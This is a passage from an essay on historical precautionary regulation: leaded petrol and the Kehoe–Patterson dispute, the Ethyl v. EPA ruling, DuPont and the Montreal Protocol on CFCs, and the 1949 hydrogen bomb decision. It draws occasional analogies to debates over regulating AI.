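Needleman (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe*, recounts that Kehoe's first control group were workers at GM's plant in Dayton who did not handle tetraethyl lead themselves. They had lead in their blood, but they worked in a building where others made the compound. When critics objected, Kehoe went to a village outside Mexico City and found lead there too. The villagers cooked in and ate from pottery that contained lead, which Kehoe had measured but dismissed as a cause.

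Kehoe compared workers exposed to lead with controls from the same polluted surroundings. Both groups absorbed lead from those surroundings, so the difference between them showed only the extra lead from the job. The comparison could therefore reveal a danger at work but not one that everybody shared. Kehoe then treated the controls' lead level as natural, although it included lead from pollution. More studies of the same kind would have repeated the error. Fisher had made the same objection to the research on smoking, but he turned out to be wrong.

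The agreement among lead specialists therefore failed two of Miller's conditions, because the evidence was not varied and the researchers were not socially diverse. But a policymaker in 1950 would have had trouble finding a qualified scientist to point this out.

### Patterson's measurements and the 1966 hearings

The challenge came from Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology. He was measuring forms of lead in rock to work out the age of the Earth, and he kept finding far more lead in his samples and chemicals than theory predicted. He built a laboratory with filtered air and purified water to keep out stray lead. Lead in other researchers' instruments, chemicals and air raised all their readings and hid the difference between polluted and clean samples.

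In 1965 Patterson published an estimate, based on geochemical reasoning, that the average American carried about 100 times the natural amount of lead. On that estimate, about 99 per cent of the lead Kehoe called normal was pollution. Patterson put the natural concentration of lead in air at 0.0005 micrograms per cubic metre and the concentration in cities at about 1, or 2,000 times as much. Later measurements of Greenland ice, deep-sea fish and ancient human remains supported the view that people had spread lead across the world. Patterson wanted scientists to call modern levels "typical" instead of "normal", because a common level can still be harmful.

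Kehoe reviewed the 1965 paper for the journal and recommended publishing it so that readers would see its faults. He thought Patterson "woefully ignorant" of biology. Patterson had shown that people carried much more lead than their ancestors, but not how many people it made ill. Patterson told Needleman in 1992 that visitors from Ethyl had offered him research money for favourable results. After he refused, he lost his contracts with the Public Health Service and the American Petroleum Institute.

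Both men testified in June 1966 before a Senate subcommittee led by Edmund Muskie. Kehoe said there was "not the slightest evidence" that people in Cincinnati were inhaling more lead than in 1937, despite the growth in traffic. Needleman, who later became a leading opponent of the lead industry, objects that the early samples came more often from industrial sites, which would have hidden a rise elsewhere. When Muskie asked whether other doctors agreed that lead was harmless below the level of obvious poisoning, Kehoe said he doubted that many would be as certain as he was.

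A week later Patterson cited figures from a national monitoring network that showed lead in Cincinnati's air rising. He also rejected the idea of a threshold, arguing that the body responds to lead by degrees and that the poisoning doctors recognised was only the extreme end. He told the senators that public health agencies should not work with an industry to decide whether its product was dangerous.

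The old consensus survived the hearings. In 1972 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences, a respected institution, found no conclusive evidence that lead in air below 2 micrograms per cubic metre added to the lead in people's blood. The committee passed on the old consensus by drawing on the same narrow group of experts. It left Patterson out, named Kehoe a consultant and asked a DuPont scientist to write two important sections of its report. The lead industry advertised the report as a clean bill of health.

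### General Motors changes sides

By then GM no longer needed lead. GM and Standard Oil had sold Ethyl in 1962, and carmakers faced new limits on the gases that cause smog. The most promising way to meet them was a catalytic converter, a device in the exhaust pipe that turns harmful gases into less harmful ones, but lead ruins the catalyst. Lead also made up a large part of the solid particles in exhaust, which the government was expected to restrict. In February 1970 Business Week (1970) quoted GM's president, Edward Cole, as saying that the company knew "no way presently" to meet strict limits on such particles with leaded petrol.

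The Clean Air Act of 1970 let the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) restrict a fuel additive if its emissions "will endanger the public health" or if it damaged pollution-control equipment. To protect that equipment, the EPA required petrol stations in January 1973 to offer unleaded petrol for cars with catalytic converters, which became common from the 1975 model year. In December, on health grounds, it ordered refiners to reduce the lead in all petrol over five years, to an average of half a gram per gallon.

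Officials found it much harder to get agreement on the health rule. Kenneth Bridbord and David Hanson, who drafted it soon after finishing their training, describe the opposition in *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead* (2009). The federal health department saw "no firm evidence" that lead from petrol harmed the general public, and the transport and commerce departments also opposed the rule. Doctors who treated children poisoned by old lead paint feared that a campaign against petrol would draw money away from their work. Drivers were queuing for fuel after the Arab oil embargo, and opponents said the rule would worsen the shortage. A lobbyist for an additive manufacturer offered Hanson a job at a much higher salary.

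Bridbord and Hanson could not translate Patterson's studies into a specific limit for petrol and expected the industry to attack the studies in court, so they did not base the rule on them. Their first proposal had depended on a formula linking lead in air to lead in blood, which independent scientists criticised. They therefore asked researchers for newer evidence and based the final rule on studies of lead in roadside dirt and dust, which young children swallow. The EPA also declined to rely on the National Academy report.

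### A court on acting without proof

Ethyl and other companies sued over the health rule. A panel of three judges struck it down in January 1975, but the full D.C. Circuit appeals court upheld it by five votes to four in March 1976, in *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency*. The court rejected the argument that officials needed proof of actual harm. Judge Skelly Wright reasoned that a hurricane endangers a town even if it turns away, so a law against danger must allow officials to act before anyone is hurt.

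As a fallback, Ethyl argued that the harm should at least be probable. Wright replied that danger depends on both probability and severity, so a less likely harm may justify action if it is severe enough. The court said the probability needed to justify action was inversely proportional to the severity of the harm, so a harm ten times as bad would justify action at a tenth of the probability.

The court also let the EPA consider lead from petrol together with lead from other sources. If food gave a child 30 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood and air added another 30, neither amount alone would count as dangerous by the standards of the time, but the total would. If officials had to show that each source was harmful on its own, they could hardly regulate any of them.

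Wright explained why certainty might come too late. Nobody had yet lived a whole life with heavy traffic exhaust, and researchers could not ethically give people lead to see what happened. They also could not find valid control groups, because exposure was so widespread. Under Kehoe's rule, the lack of such proof had been a reason to keep using leaded petrol, but the court accepted that a regulator could act without that proof.

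The ruling gives only limited support to the argument that, on the same reasoning, even a small chance of a catastrophe from AI could justify regulation. The judges were interpreting a statute in which Congress had chosen the word "endanger", while another section of the same law required an actual "adverse effect". They also refused to let officials act on "hunches or wild guesses". Everyone in the case agreed that lead was toxic in high doses and that people absorbed some of it from the air, but they disagreed about how much. Even with that agreement, four of the nine judges dissented. Forecasts of AI catastrophe have no established starting point of that kind.

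### Needleman's study of children's teeth

The best-known evidence of harm to apparently healthy children appeared three years after the ruling, in *Deficits in psychologic and classroom performance of children* (1979). Herbert Needleman and colleagues measured the lead stored in children's teeth, because blood mainly shows recent exposure. They compared 58 children with high lead levels to 100 with low levels, none of whom had been diagnosed with lead poisoning. The high-lead children did significantly worse on an intelligence test and on measures of attention and speech processing. None of the 39 other variables the researchers checked explained the differences. Teachers also rated the classroom behaviour of all 2,146 children whose teeth the team had analysed, and problems became more common as lead levels rose. If Kehoe had been right about a threshold, children this far below it should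 not have shown this pattern.

Families exposed to more lead may still have differed in unmeasured ways. The psychologist Claire Ernhart accused Needleman of leaving out data on about 100 children and failing to account properly for other influences on intelligence, Education Week (1992) reported. Federal investigators concluded in 1994 that Needleman had misrepresented details of his methods and published incorrectly plotted graphs. They asked for corrections but found him not guilty of scientific misconduct, according to Sklaroff (1994), in *Health Column*.

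By then the case against lead no longer depended on Needleman's study. More than a dozen other researchers had found harm at lower and lower levels, according to *Lead Industry Accusations Don't Hold Water* (1994), a campaign group's summary in LEAD Action News. The summary quotes a 1993 National Academy of Sciences report that linked about 10 micrograms per decilitre to problems in children's growth, thinking and schoolwork. The older consensus had depended on one laboratory, so it was far more vulnerable to a mistake like Kehoe's.

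### How the phase-out produced its own evidence

As lead in petrol fell, researchers could observe something close to an experiment they could not have run deliberately. National health surveys took blood samples from 1976 to 1980, and lead in Americans' blood fell in step with lead in their petrol. The average for children fell from 15 micrograms per decilitre in 1978 to 3.6 by the 1990s. The share of children aged one to five with more than 10 micrograms per decilitre fell by 98 per cent between the late 1970s and 1999 to 2002. Cleaner food and the removal of lead paint helped, but Bridbord and Hanson report that researchers attribute most of the decline to the removal of lead from petrol. Studies on six continents found the same strong correlation between lead in petrol and lead in blood.

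Lower exposure also made subtler harm easier to find. In the early 1970s nearly every American child had more than 10 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood, so researchers had almost no children with low levels for comparison. Once more children had low levels, researchers could detect effects that Kehoe's methods would have missed.

The government still nearly reversed course. In August 1981 the Reagan administration announced a review of the lead limits that was widely expected to loosen them, but in October 1982 it tightened them. Loeb notes in *Leading the Charge* that many refiners who had opposed lead rules for decades now opposed weakening them. This was probably because they had already spent money on making unleaded petrol, and looser limits would have rewarded competitors who had not.

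Joel Schwartz, an EPA economist, used the blood data in the agency's 1985 cost-benefit analysis. The EPA compared refiners' extra costs with savings on medical care, special schooling and car repairs, and found that the benefits were much larger. It then cut the lead limit for leaded petrol to a tenth of a gram per gallon from January 1986. Congress banned leaded petrol for road vehicles from 1996.

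### The converter or the health evidence?

Type Investigations (2000) credits the catalytic converter with ending the use of leaded petrol in the United States, and the order of events supports that view. The EPA required unleaded petrol for cars with converters almost a year before it adopted the health rule, which lawsuits then delayed until 1976. When GM changed sides, it divided the industries that had defended lead together since the 1920s.

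Much of the lead reduction expected under the health rule also depended on the converter. An earlier draft would have limited leaded petrol to 1.25 grams of lead per gallon. The final version set an average of 0.5 grams across all petrol, leaded and unleaded, and according to the court the EPA expected both versions to allow the same total amount of lead. For that to be true, leaded petrol had to make up 40 per cent of sales (0.5 / 1.25), so the agency was counting on unleaded petrol, most of it for cars with converters, to make up the other 60 per cent.

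But the converter cannot explain the later cuts. Older cars could have kept burning heavily leaded petrol for many years, and only a health-based limit applied to them. Bridbord and Hanson also feared that carmakers would invent an engine that met the smog limits with leaded petrol, and then the converter rule would have protected nobody from lead. They had drafted the health rule and so had reason to stress its importance, but the cuts of the mid-1980s support their view, because new cars already used unleaded petrol by then. Many other countries did not require converters on every car and had to justify a ban mainly on health grounds. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in July 2021.

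American policy therefore changed when it did because of the catalytic converter, and the government went on to remove lead altogether because of the health evidence. Expert consensus explains little of the change in the 1970s, since the health department, the National Academy committee and many doctors still doubted that lead from petrol did much harm. Carmakers and the EPA could agree on unleaded petrol for different reasons, which is what Sunstein calls an incompletely theorised agreement. GM supported it to protect converters, without having to concede that lead had harmed anyone.

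## Ozone-depleting chemicals: an industry that changed its position

In March 1988, DuPont announced that it would stop making chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals it had sold for decades and still made more of than any other company. General Motors had given up less when it turned against leaded petrol, because it no longer owned a share of the company that sold the additive. Six months before DuPont's announcement, governments had signed the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to cut production of CFCs, while scientists were still arguing about what had caused the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica.

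General Motors' laboratories also developed CFCs, in the late 1920s, under Thomas Midgley, who had found the lead additive. CFCs are not flammable or poisonous, which made them much safer in refrigerators than earlier fluids. Manufacturers later used them to propel aerosol sprays, blow foam and clean electronic parts. By the mid-1970s DuPont had more than half of American CFC production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's, according to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997).

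### The forecast of 1974

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms per molecule instead of two. Most of it lies in the stratosphere, roughly 15 to 30 kilometres up, where it absorbs ultraviolet light that can cause skin cancer. In the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock found that nearly all the CFCs ever released were still in the air. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, tried to work out what would eventually happen to them.

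They found nothing in the lower atmosphere that would remove CFCs. Rain does not wash them out, because they hardly dissolve in water, and the sunlight that reaches the lower air passes through them without breaking them. So they drift upwards until, at about 20 to 40 kilometres, they meet stronger ultraviolet light, which splits off a chlorine atom (Cl). The chlorine then reacts with ozone (O₃):

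Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

In the upper line, chlorine takes an oxygen atom from ozone, leaving ordinary oxygen (O₂) and chlorine monoxide (ClO). In the lower line, the chlorine monoxide reacts with a free oxygen atom to form O₂, which releases the chlorine to start again. One chlorine atom can therefore destroy a great many ozone molecules. The cycle pauses if the chlorine takes hydrogen from methane and becomes hydrogen chloride, and it ends when the chlorine drifts low enough for rain to remove it.

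Molina and Rowland estimated that CFCs last 40 to 150 years in the atmosphere. A gas released at a constant rate builds up until the amount in the air roughly equals yearly emissions multiplied by the gas's average lifetime. In 1974 the air held about five years' worth of CFC emissions, so even if production stopped growing, the amount would rise to between 8 and 30 times that level. It would also fall slowly once emissions ended. With an average lifetime of 100 years, about 60 per cent of the CFCs in the air would still be there 50 years after the last release.

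All of this was a forecast, since nobody had measured a loss of ozone or treated a patient injured by CFCs. Doll and Hill had started with lung cancer patients and looked for the cause, whereas Molina and Rowland started with a cause and calculated the harm that might follow decades later. Warnings of an AI catastrophe are forecasts too, but the chemists had the advantage that scientists could time each reaction in their argument in a laboratory and use instruments to look for each gas.

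The calculation also left out all reactions except those between gases, because chemists knew almost nothing about how chlorine behaved on the surface of particles in the stratosphere.

### Spray cans, and ten years of argument

Congress began hearings before the end of 1974. Pielke's *Technological Chicken and Regulatory Egg* reports that a task force under President Gerald Ford called CFC releases "a legitimate cause for concern" and recommended rules to restrict them. DuPont asked for a delay of two or three years while scientists resolved the uncertainties, and joined other companies in spending a few million dollars on research. It promised to stop production if credible research showed "a significant threat to health or the environment". Robert Kehoe had made a similar promise about leaded petrol in 1925. DuPont also warned that businesses connected with CFCs employed more than 200,000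 Americans.

Many consumers and companies acted before there was proof. In 1975 Johnson Wax, a large maker of household products, announced that it would stop using CFCs in its sprays. Other large companies followed, which put as much as a quarter of DuPont's CFC sales at risk. Oregon banned CFC aerosols, New York required labels on them, and in 1978 the federal government banned most of them. As Pielke points out, Congress began with "nonessential" uses that already had substitutes. Giving up one kind of spray can be a minor inconvenience, so the ban could make sense even to someone who thought the forecast was probably wrong.

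The ban cost American manufacturers much more. European governments rejected the American approach, and their companies kept selling CFCs for aerosols. Maxwell and Briscoe report an estimate that American producers lost 20 per cent of the world market. They were left with more factories than they needed, and for over a decade they could not raise their prices faster than inflation.

The National Academy of Sciences had predicted that CFCs would eventually destroy 16 per cent of the ozone layer, and in 1980 the EPA proposed to restrict their remaining uses and in time ban them. DuPont helped to found a lobbying group, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, to oppose the proposal. In 1982 and 1983 the academy lowered its estimate of the likely loss to between 2 and 4 per cent, which seemed to help the industry's case. The Reagan administration already had little interest in new rules, and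 the EPA's proposal stalled.

By the late 1970s, DuPont had identified several possible substitutes for CFCs, but they were either too toxic or too expensive. It withdrew funding from the research, reasoning that nobody would pay more for a substitute while CFCs were still on sale.

*Du Pont*, Greenpeace's hostile history of the company, quotes DuPont's 1979 statement that "No ozone depletion has ever been detected". This fairly described the evidence at the time. But the company's promise offered little protection if DuPont would stop only after someone detected a loss. By then the damage would have begun, and the CFCs already in the air would prolong it for decades.

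### The ozone hole and the Montreal Protocol

In 1985 British scientists reported that a large part of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every spring. Models had predicted only slow thinning over many years. Some scientists blamed chlorine from industry, while others suspected natural causes. Maxwell and Briscoe argue that the word "hole" frightened the public in a way that a declining trend could not, so the discovery changed the politics before scientists could explain the loss.

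CFC use was also growing again. By the mid-1980s, growth in refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam had more than made up for the fall in American use of CFC aerosols. In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, put this growth into models like those in a recent report from the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the United Nations weather agency. Nearly every scenario they tried led to a significant loss of ozone. DuPont's managers accepted their conclusion that production should not rise above its existing level. In September 1986 the Alliance announced that it supported international limits, and DuPont then announced its support too.

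A cap on production would not have stopped chlorine from building up in the atmosphere. EPA officials said that stopping the buildup would take an immediate cut of 85 per cent, which implies that the atmosphere was removing CFCs only about 15 per cent as fast as people were adding them. On that estimate, chlorine would have kept building up even if production had been halved.

The Montreal Protocol, adopted on 16 September 1987, required governments to halve CFC production by the end of the century. The EPA and environmental groups had wanted to end production within ten years, and DuPont had wanted to take 20 to 30.

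When governments signed the Montreal Protocol, atmospheric scientists broadly agreed that CFCs carried chlorine into the stratosphere, that chlorine destroyed ozone, and that continued growth in production would do serious damage. DuPont's scientists agreed, although the company said publicly that current emissions posed no imminent hazard. Scientists did not yet agree on what caused the Antarctic ozone hole, the most alarming evidence of the hazard, and they had not established that ozone was declining over the rest of the world.

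The explanation came within weeks. Research aircraft had flown into the hole and found chlorine monoxide, the molecule that forms halfway through the cycle Molina and Rowland had described. Their account had left a gap about particles, which turned out to be important. Clouds form in the extremely cold air over Antarctica in winter, and reactions on the cloud particles turn chlorine from harmless compounds into forms that attack ozone when sunlight returns. Molina and Rowland had been right about chlorine in 1974, but they had not predicted that the damage would be worst over Antarctica.

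In March 1988 an international group of scientists, the Ozone Trends Panel, reported that ozone had already fallen by 1.7 to 3 per cent over the northern hemisphere, and by up to 6 per cent in winter. The models had not predicted losses that large so soon. Less than a week after the report, DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs completely.

### Why DuPont changed its mind

DuPont said that it had followed the science. One of its executives told Congress that nobody had discussed the decision's financial effect during the week they made it. The political scientist Peter Haas also gives knowledge a central role, crediting a network of atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials in several countries who shared an understanding of the problem and persuaded governments to act. McFarland, the only industry member of the Ozone Trends Panel, connected DuPont to this network, and he and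 Steed recommended the phase-out as soon as the report was public.

This explanation fits DuPont's position in 1988 better than its position in 1986. When DuPont first supported limits, scientists were still disputing the cause of the ozone hole. European producers had access to the same research, but they accepted limits reluctantly and only at levels that let output keep growing. Their reluctance suggests that the evidence alone did not persuade DuPont.

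Maxwell and Briscoe, who interviewed DuPont officials, think profit mattered more than the company admitted. The main CFCs had earned little since the late 1970s. DuPont expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, and few rivals had the engineering skill to make them. But customers would switch only if governments restricted the cheaper product. Most customers would hardly notice the higher price, because the chemical was a small part of the cost of a finished appliance. If a refrigerator contained $2 worth of CFC, a substitute at ten times the price would add only $18.

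Smith (1998), in *Ethics of Du Pont's CFC Strategy 1975–1995*, records that DuPont's CFC patents expired in the 1940s. If that is correct, a popular version of this theory, that DuPont supported a ban because its patents were running out, cannot be right. Smith also rules out a change of management as the cause, because DuPont's approach to management had been the same during its years of resistance.

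The profit theory does not explain the timing well. DuPont already had thin margins and a list of possible substitutes around 1980, yet it fought regulation for several more years and cut its research on alternatives. According to Maxwell and Briscoe, the large European producers had the same long-term interest in selling substitutes but still held back. The prospect of profit made limits easier for DuPont to accept, but something else must have persuaded it to accept them in 1986.

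Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, and the policy scholar Edward Parson point to the industry's fear that the United States would regulate alone. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, had sued the EPA for failing to follow up its 1980 finding that CFCs endangered the public. According to NRDC's *Clean Air Warrior*, the settlement required the agency to decide on domestic limits by 1986. If only the United States imposed limits, American companies could have lost customers to foreign rivals, as they had after the aerosol ban, whereas a treaty would bind those rivals too.

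NRDC has an obvious reason to credit its own lawsuit, but other evidence supports the claim. Steed and the Alliance's director both believed that strict domestic rules were inevitable unless the industry acted. DuPont supported the treaty only once American officials could assure the company that the terms would not favour European producers. Those producers faced no similar threat at home, which would explain why they changed their position later.

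Fear of acting alone best explains the change in 1986, but it doesn't explain 1988 as well, when DuPont went beyond a treaty that already covered its competitors. New evidence seems to have mattered more by then, partly because DuPont knew that the panel's findings would bring tighter rules, and one of its vice-presidents wanted the company to get the credit for moving first. The threat of regulation also depended on the scientists, since the EPA could hardly have proposed a ban without their forecast.

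DuPont earned less from the change than it had hoped. Electronics companies learned to clean circuit boards with water, or to skip cleaning, instead of buying a new chemical. Congress taxed the windfall profits on the remaining CFCs and limited hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which DuPont had planned to sell as substitutes because they do less damage to ozone. Maxwell and Briscoe still recommend looking for companies that expect to gain from a rule, and they call the resulting alliances "coalitions of the green and the greedy". They doubted that supporters of climate policy would find such convenient allies.

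### How the treaty works

The Montreal Protocol restricts trade in the listed chemicals between members and non-members. As more countries joined, a country that stayed out to take over its rivals' business would lose export customers, and a non-member that relied on imports would lose its suppliers. Before the treaty, by contrast, countries that refused to act had gained from American restraint after 1978. Every member of the United Nations has since ratified the treaty.

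Scientific reviews allowed governments to begin with a weak agreement and strengthen it. A panel of scientists assesses the ozone layer at least every four years, and member governments can use its findings to speed up cuts to chemicals already on the list without negotiating and ratifying a new treaty. In June 1990, after scientists had explained the ozone hole, governments replaced the 50 per cent cut with a complete phase-out of CFCs by 2000. The United States later moved its deadline up to the end of 1995, with DuPont's encouragement.

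The assessments take a long time to prepare. For the 2026 edition, NOAA, the US ocean and atmosphere agency, lists successive drafts, an outside review, and then a meeting in Geneva to agree on the summary. Members can still reject the scientists' advice, but they do not have to start each negotiation by arguing about whose scientists to believe.

Poorer countries had a strong objection to the treaty. Industrialised countries used more than 80 per cent of the world's CFCs and were now asking others to give up cheap refrigeration to repair the damage. But demand in developing countries was growing fast enough to undo everyone else's cuts. The 1990 agreement set up the Multilateral Fund, through which richer members pay for developing countries to switch to other chemicals and equipment. Developing countries also got later deadlines. DuPont and its rivals had opposed a rule forcing companies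 to license the new technology, and developing countries did not get one.

The fund is still active, and in November 2026 members agreed on a budget of $695 million for 2027 to 2029, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's administrative office. Of this, $360 million is new money and the rest is left over from earlier years. Much of the budget will help countries replace HCFCs and hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), a later group of substitutes that don't deplete the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. Members added HFCs to the treaty in 2016.

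### When the ozone layer will recover

Countries have phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat, but CFCs already in the air will take decades to break down. On current policies, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. These dates come from the 2022 assessment, as reported in WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The full 2026 assessment is due at the end of the year.

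Weather affects the size of the hole so much that any one year is a poor guide to this recovery. WMO (2026) ranked the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. In 2026 an unusually strong ring of winds around Antarctica kept the air inside cold, and the hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of records. NOAA (2026) still expects the ozone layer to recover later this century. Paul Newman, who has long studied ozone for NASA, estimated that the 2026 hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if levels of ozone-depleting chemicals in the air had been as high as in 2000.

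An exemption in the treaty may cause a longer delay. The limits do not cover ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as raw material for other products, because negotiators expected production to decline and only about 0.5 per cent to leak. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) describes a study, published in April 2026, which found that this use rose by 163 per cent between 2000 and 2024 and that about 3.6 per cent leaks. According to the study, leaks at current rates would delay recovery outside the polar regions by about seven years, to around 2073. That implies a date of about 2066 without the leaks, much later than the 2040 in the 2022 assessment, so the two must measure recovery differently, and the length of the delay is more informative than the date.

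## The hydrogen bomb in 1949 and gene splicing in 1975: scientists who asked for restraint before any harm

CFCs were already in millions of homes when Molina and Rowland forecast the loss of ozone. Scientists have occasionally asked for restraint earlier, before anyone had made the thing they feared. In October 1949 the US government's senior advisers on nuclear weapons recommended against developing a hydrogen bomb, and President Harry Truman overruled them three months later. In July 1974 a group of biologists asked colleagues around the world to put off certain gene-splicing experiments, and as far as anyone knows, all of them complied.

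### The advice of October 1949

The atomic bombs of 1945 got their energy from fission, the splitting of heavy atoms such as uranium. A hydrogen bomb, which physicists then called the "Super", uses a fission bomb to heat deuterium, a form of hydrogen, until its atoms fuse. Deuterium is cheap and adding more makes a bigger explosion, so the weapon's explosive power has no natural upper limit.

In September 1949 an American aircraft picked up radioactive debris from the first Soviet atomic test. In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, York (1975) recalls that most American atomic scientists had expected the Soviet Union to need four or five years after the war. The test came four years and six weeks after the first American one, yet most officials were shocked. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency in charge of nuclear weapons, asked its General Advisory Committee whether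 to respond with an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb, then called the Super. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos, chaired the committee. Eight of its nine members met on 29 and 30 October, including Enrico Fermi, who had built the first nuclear reactor, and James Conant, the president of Harvard.

None of the eight supported an all-out effort. The General Advisory Committee (1949) gave the Super a better than even chance of working within five years, but warned that only a full test could show whether a design was sound. The members supported other work on nuclear weapons. They wanted more fission bombs, including small ones for the battlefield, and backed a planned test that would use a little fusion fuel to make a fission bomb more efficient. They objected to the Super because using a weapon of that size would inevitably kill enormous numbers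 of civilians.

They also doubted it was worth the money. A blast spreads in three dimensions, so its radius grows roughly with the cube root of its energy, and the area it destroys grows with the square of that radius. A bomb with 1,000 times the energy therefore destroys about 100 times the area. Lee DuBridge, a member of the committee, estimated that each Super would use materials that could make eight fission bombs, and that about thirty fission bombs would be as effective against any realistic target. After allowing for other costs, DuBridge thought the Super would be only two or three times cheaper per unit of area destroyed.

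The members disagreed about what the United States should promise. Six of them, including Oppenheimer and Conant, wanted to renounce the Super unconditionally and hoped that other countries would follow. They argued that if the Soviet Union built one and used it, the United States could retaliate just as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs. Fermi and the physicist Isidor Rabi used stronger moral language, calling the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", but made the more cautious proposal that the president invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop it. The pledge would not need inspectors, because the United States could probably detect another country's test from a distance.

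The majority never explained why Stalin would follow the American example. Nine days before the report, Oppenheimer himself had written that it would be folly to oppose exploring the weapon.

### The case for building it

Experts outside the committee were divided. Edward Teller, a physicist who had wanted to build the Super since the early 1940s, warned Los Alamos that if the Soviet Union demonstrated one first, "our situation will be hopeless". Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Radiation Laboratory at Berkeley, and his colleague Luis Alvarez told Senator Brien McMahon that the Soviets might already be ahead. They had little evidence for this. They pointed out that a leading Soviet physicist was an authority on the light elements, and that the Soviet Union had reason to concentrate on a new weapon instead of trying to catch up in atomic bombs.

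Lewis Strauss, one of the five members of the AEC, made the fullest case to Truman against renouncing the bomb. In *Letter to President Harry S Truman*, Strauss (1949) gave the bomb a better than even chance of working, as the committee had. But he did not expect the Soviet Union, "a government of atheists", to give it up on moral grounds or to believe an American promise to do so. If the United States renounced the weapon and then changed its mind during a crisis, the Soviet Union might see the reversal as preparation for war. Strauss also noted that some members of the committee had recommended research on such a weapon in June 1945. McMahon saw no moral difference between one Super and the 143 fission bombs that would destroy the same 1,000 square miles.

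So the two sides largely agreed on the technical odds but disagreed about Soviet intentions and morality, and physicists had no special authority on either.

The AEC was also divided. In *Development of a “Super” Bomb*, Lilienthal (1949), the AEC's chairman, told Truman that he and two of the other four commissioners opposed going ahead. Henry Smyth, one of those two, argued that a refusal would be easier to reverse than a decision to proceed at full speed. The two who favoured the bomb, Strauss and Gordon Dean, still recommended approaching the Soviet Union secretly about arms control first.

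Truman asked the secretaries of state and defence to advise him together with Lilienthal. Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, could not see how setting an example would persuade "a paranoid adversary" to disarm, and the heads of the armed forces called a Soviet monopoly "intolerable". On 31 January 1950 the three advisers met Truman for seven minutes. According to a 1982 essay in The New York Review of Books by McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser, Truman asked whether the Russians could build the bomb, everyone nodded, and Truman said that in that case "we have no choice". Opponents of an AI slowdown now make the same argument about China. In public, Truman announced only that the AEC would "continue its work" on all atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb, according to the Truman Library's *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950).

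In a Gallup poll that week, 73 per cent of Americans supported building the bomb and 18 per cent opposed it. But about half wanted to seek an agreement with the Soviet Union before deciding. The public had heard little of the argument because Truman had forbidden officials and scientific advisers to discuss it in public.

### What a delay would have cost

The United States exploded its first large hydrogen device in November 1952, with a force of 10 megatons (10 million tons of TNT). In August 1953 the Soviet Union tested a 0.4-megaton bomb that used some fusion fuel. According to Physics Today's *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb*, American experts tend not to count it as a "true" hydrogen bomb, partly because its design could not be scaled up without limit. The United States had already tested a slightly larger bomb that used fission alone. The Soviet Union did not test a hydrogen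 bomb that could be scaled up without limit until November 1955.

York, a physicist who had run a nuclear weapons laboratory, asked what would have happened if the United States had held back on the hydrogen bomb and the Soviet Union had not. He assumed that the Soviet test of August 1953 would have set off an American crash programme. The real programme took 33 months from Truman's announcement to the first large explosion, so one started in August 1953 would have succeeded by about the spring of 1956. Better computers and the results of the smaller fusion experiments might have shortened that time. York then compared two alternative histories with the real one.

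| First large hydrogen explosion | What happened | Worst plausible case | Most probable case |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | November 1952 | Late 1955 to spring 1956 | Late 1955 to spring 1956 |
| Soviet Union | November 1955 | November 1955 | 1957 or 1958 |

Even in the worst case, the two countries would have developed the hydrogen bomb within months of each other, and building a useful number of weapons after a first test usually takes years. The United States would also have had its atomic bombs. *What If Truman Hadn't Ordered the H-bomb Crash Program?* (Wellerstein, 2012) puts the 1955 totals at 3,057 American atomic bombs and 200 Soviet ones. York concluded that the committee's advice would have been safe to follow, but a later American programme might not have found the crucial design as quickly.

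In his most probable case, York assumes that the American tests spurred the Soviet programme, and later evidence from Russia supports this. *The Race Accelerates*, a history by Goncharov, a physicist who worked on the Soviet bomb, reports that Soviet leaders put off any new decision on the hydrogen bomb until Truman's announcement. A high-level committee took up the subject four days later, and before the end of February the government had ordered its scientists to build the bomb. The scientists spent years on designs that could not match the power of the American device. In March 1954, reports of another huge American explosion convinced them that a better design must exist, and they found it within weeks.

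The Soviets may also have learned something from the fallout. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) argues that debris from the 1952 test could have revealed the main secret, that the fusion fuel had been strongly compressed. But Wellerstein notes that the Soviets later claimed to have bungled their analysis of the debris.

American restraint would probably have slowed the Soviet hydrogen bomb programme without stopping it. Goncharov records in *Beginnings of the Soviet H-Bomb Program* that the Soviet government ordered research on the weapon in June 1948, three months after the spy Klaus Fuchs handed over a detailed American design. That autumn, Andrei Sakharov thought of the basic design for the 1953 bomb. The committee majority was therefore too hopeful that the Soviet Union would follow an American example, but it had good reason to think that the United States could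 safely wait.

Bundy accepted York's technical argument but not its politics, because he thought no president could have survived refusing to build the bomb and then seeing the Soviet Union apparently succeed. He thought Truman chose correctly from the options his advisers gave him, but that they had left out the most promising one, which was to turn the Fermi–Rabi pledge into a ban on testing hydrogen bombs. Neither country could rely on such a weapon without testing it, and each could detect the other's tests from outside. Nobody in the government seems to have studied the idea or asked Fermi and Rabi to develop it, and after the 1952 test it was too late. Bundy did not claim that Stalin would have agreed. The two countries did ban tests in the atmosphere in 1963, without inspection, but by then both had hydrogen bombs.

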